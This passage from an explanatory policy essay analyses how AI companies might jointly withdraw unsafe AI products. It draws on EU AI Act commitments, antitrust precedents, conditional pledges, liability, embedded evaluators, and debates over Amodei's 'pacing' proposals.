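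The Commission, however, deals with providers one at a time. Italy's data protection authority has done the same under older privacy law, acting against ChatGPT and the companion app Replika in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. A regulator would need to act against every provider with the same flaw on the same day to keep customers from moving to another unsafe system.

The AI Act may offer a way for companies to withdraw unsafe systems together. Before requesting action from a provider, the Commission can hold talks with it and make binding any commitments to reduce risk that the provider offers. The Commission could therefore hold parallel talks with several companies and make similar commitments binding on all of them. Each company would deal with the Commission, so none would have to trust a rival's promise.

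A European order would do little to end the waiting elsewhere. In the earlier war-of-attrition example, each firm loses $10 million a month and the prize is $600 million, so the mean wait is 30 months. If Europe accounts for a fifth of both amounts and a joint order removes the products there, each firm loses $8 million a month elsewhere and competes for a prize of $480 million. The mean wait is still 30 months. The order would shorten the wait only if it also changed the firms' position outside Europe, perhaps by giving injured people there new evidence for their lawsuits.

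### Agreements between firms

A company may withdraw its own product whenever it likes, including after a rival has done so. Two competitors take a greater legal risk if they agree that both will withdraw. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to stop selling a product clearly restricts supply.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe construction, but the court said that arguments against competition itself should go to Congress. AI companies that agreed to withdraw dangerous products couldn't safely assume that a judge would treat their safety argument differently. They may still lobby together for a law that removes the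 products, because US law protects joint appeals to the government.

European law allows more exceptions. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition.

In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed an agreement among the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Customers might pay more for a machine, but they would save on electricity, and the manufacturers would still compete in other ways. In 2008, however, the European Court of Justice held that the purpose of a plan to reduce excess capacity in Irish beef processing was to restrict competition. Under the plan, some processors would have left the industry, and those that stayed would have compensated them.

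The buyout in the first section, in which the surviving firm pays its rival to leave, closely resembles the beef plan. A joint rollback to safer versions is closer to the washing-machine agreement, because every company stays in the market. Even then, the companies would have to show who benefits, because the Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only if the people who gain them overlap substantially with the product's customers. A joint withdrawal of chatbots that harm their own users would therefore be easier to defend than one of facial recognition, where the victims are seldom the customers.

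Competition law came up again in 2026, when Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him admitting that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

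An antitrust exemption might be enough to let companies withdraw together if they face a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to let them enforce penalties against each other, which would make the agreement more like a cartel. A government could limit that danger with a fixed-term exemption that covers only the removal of a named system an outside body has found unsafe and excludes any discussion of prices or customers.

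### Pledges to stop when others stop

A conditional pledge ("we'll withdraw if you do") is simpler than a formal agreement. Its effect depends on which of the situations described in the first section the companies face.

| Situation | If one firm makes the pledge | If both firms make a binding pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid harm | Neither withdraws | Neither withdraws |
| War of attrition | That firm withdraws and its rival stays | Both withdraw |
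| Coordination problem | The rival can safely go first, and both roll back | Both roll back |

When firms don't pay for the harm their systems cause, a pledge to withdraw once a rival does never takes effect, because neither firm withdraws first. In the coordination problem, the pledge is believable even without a penalty, because a firm whose rival has withdrawn does better by withdrawing too.

Such a pledge is harder to secure in a war of attrition. A firm bound by it can never win the prize, so it has no reason to keep losing money. It leaves, and its rival takes the market without having promised anything. Each firm would therefore want to be bound only once the other has also signed. If both are bound, neither can win, so both should withdraw at once.

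The firms would still need something to hold them to the pledge. Each could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it stayed after the other had left. In the earlier example, a deposit of more than $600 million would cancel the whole prize. A deposit of $500 million would leave a prize of $100 million and cut the mean wait from 30 months to five. But competition law might forbid such an agreement between competitors.

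A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn supports a different kind of pledge. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks), and each divides its resources between speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

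In the race, a firm has less need to hurry when its rival is slower. But a commitment to withdraw could discourage rivals from withdrawing, because a firm in a war of attrition will stay if its rival is sure to leave. The Chicago result therefore supports promises to develop new models slowly, but it doesn't show that a company can persuade rivals to withdraw their products by promising to withdraw its own.

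In the model, a catastrophe hurts every firm, including any that have left the race. Because leaving wouldn't protect them, firms may continue even when they expect the race as a whole to do them more harm than good. A similar shared danger made firms slower to withdraw alone in the earlier example. The danger also gives firms a selfish reason to support common rules, which could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

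Amodei relies on a less formal kind of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claims those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. If recruits and customers rewarded a withdrawal in this way, rivals would gain less by staying in the market. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set a good example without being in the lead.

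### Liability and outside evaluators

Liability works without cooperation between companies, and small increases in liability greatly shortened the wait in the earlier example. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A start-up worth $1 billion would expect to pay at most $10 million a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying more than $1 billion. A company worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was after its shares came on the market, could pay in full.

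For rare disasters, liability could therefore drive out the large company and leave its customers to a small one with less to lose. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem by making the small company pay for the risk in advance, if insurers could estimate the risk and were willing to cover it.

Evaluators working inside a company could help its rivals trust that it has withdrawn a system. Under Amodei's September proposal, they would have the same kind of access as employees, check that the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would adopt the idea too. After a withdrawal, an evaluator could check that the company had also stopped running the system for business customers and its own staff.

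Evaluators would have to report quickly to be useful to rivals. Anthropic's risk reports come out every three to six months, so a competitor relying on them might learn of a change half a year late. Evaluators would also need permission to tell competitors what they found, or at least to confirm publicly that a system had been shut off. These changes wouldn't affect what a company earns by keeping its system on the market, so evaluators can't solve the problem of companies not paying for the harm they cause unless their findings also lead to fines or lawsuits.

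Evaluators' independence also matters. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, claims that METR has indirect ties to Anthropic through one of its funders. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The yearly payments are about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could afford to lose the contract, although the managers responsible for it might disagree. Rivals would probably trust an evaluator more if a government or an industry-wide fund paid for it.

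### What "pacing" would do to products in service

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mainly proposes slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks can keep up. In November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. None of them is specifically about removing a product, though a failed test could lead to that. According to Scripps News, Amodei also wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally.

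Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow down but said companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would shelve the new abilities and leave existing products on sale.

A pause that leaves dangerous products in use can be worse for the companies than a joint rollback. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms that are ahead of safety research pause, but not return to an older version. The table adds that option, using the earlier values of r = 3, α = 2, β = 1, a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and safety research at half the firms' maximum speed. It assumes that a rollback ends the danger immediately and reduces profits to what they were when the older version was current. Each figure shows how much better or worse off the firms would be than if they both raced forever.

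| How far both firms are ahead of safety research | Both pause until it catches up | Both roll back to a safe version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 periods of full-speed progress | +3% | +10% |
| 0.1 periods | −7% | +5% |
| 0.2 periods | −17% | −5% |

At 0.1 periods ahead, firms that would refuse to pause together would gain by rolling back together. They would lose some profit immediately but no longer risk losing all of it while they wait. At 0.2 periods ahead, they would rather race than do either. These figures compare only joint choices, so each firm would still need to believe that the other would roll back. The figures also depend on the made-up values, but they suggest that a plan to pace development should include the models already in use.

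The "Pacing the Frontier" letter would at first do little to help companies withdraw unsafe systems. If the tools it calls for included a reliable way to check that a model was no longer running, they would later shorten the time it takes to detect hidden use. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal penalty for keeping an unsafe product on sale. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which could increase trust among the companies that signed it.

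### The objection that coordination protects incumbents

Critics from different political camps suspect that the leading companies want coordination for their own benefit. *The American Conservative* predicts that pacing would create a cartel, because new companies could not afford to comply with the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down.

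If companies can discuss how fast to introduce safety measures, they can also agree to introduce them slowly. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting that they had conspired.

The objection is stronger against pacing than against withdrawal. A company that slows development keeps selling its current products while newcomers find it harder to catch up, whereas one that withdraws a product gives up revenue and may lose customers to newcomers. Companies could still use a joint withdrawal to serve themselves, either by removing old, cheap models so that customers have to buy expensive new ones, or by setting conditions for returning to the market that only they could meet. An outside finding that the product is dangerous, and one safety standard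 for old and new companies, would make both tactics harder.

However, newcomers can't be exempt, because customers would then move to them. The same applies to models that anyone can download. If half of a departing company's customers switched to a free model that nobody could recall, the prize for outlasting that company and the average wait before withdrawing would both fall by about half. The companies would withdraw sooner, but many people would still be using an unsafe system.

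The Chicago researchers' model supports some of what the critics fear. As more firms join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Reducing the number of firms is less promising for products already in service. A monopolist has no rival to wait for, but it still has no financial reason to withdraw a product if other people bear the harm.
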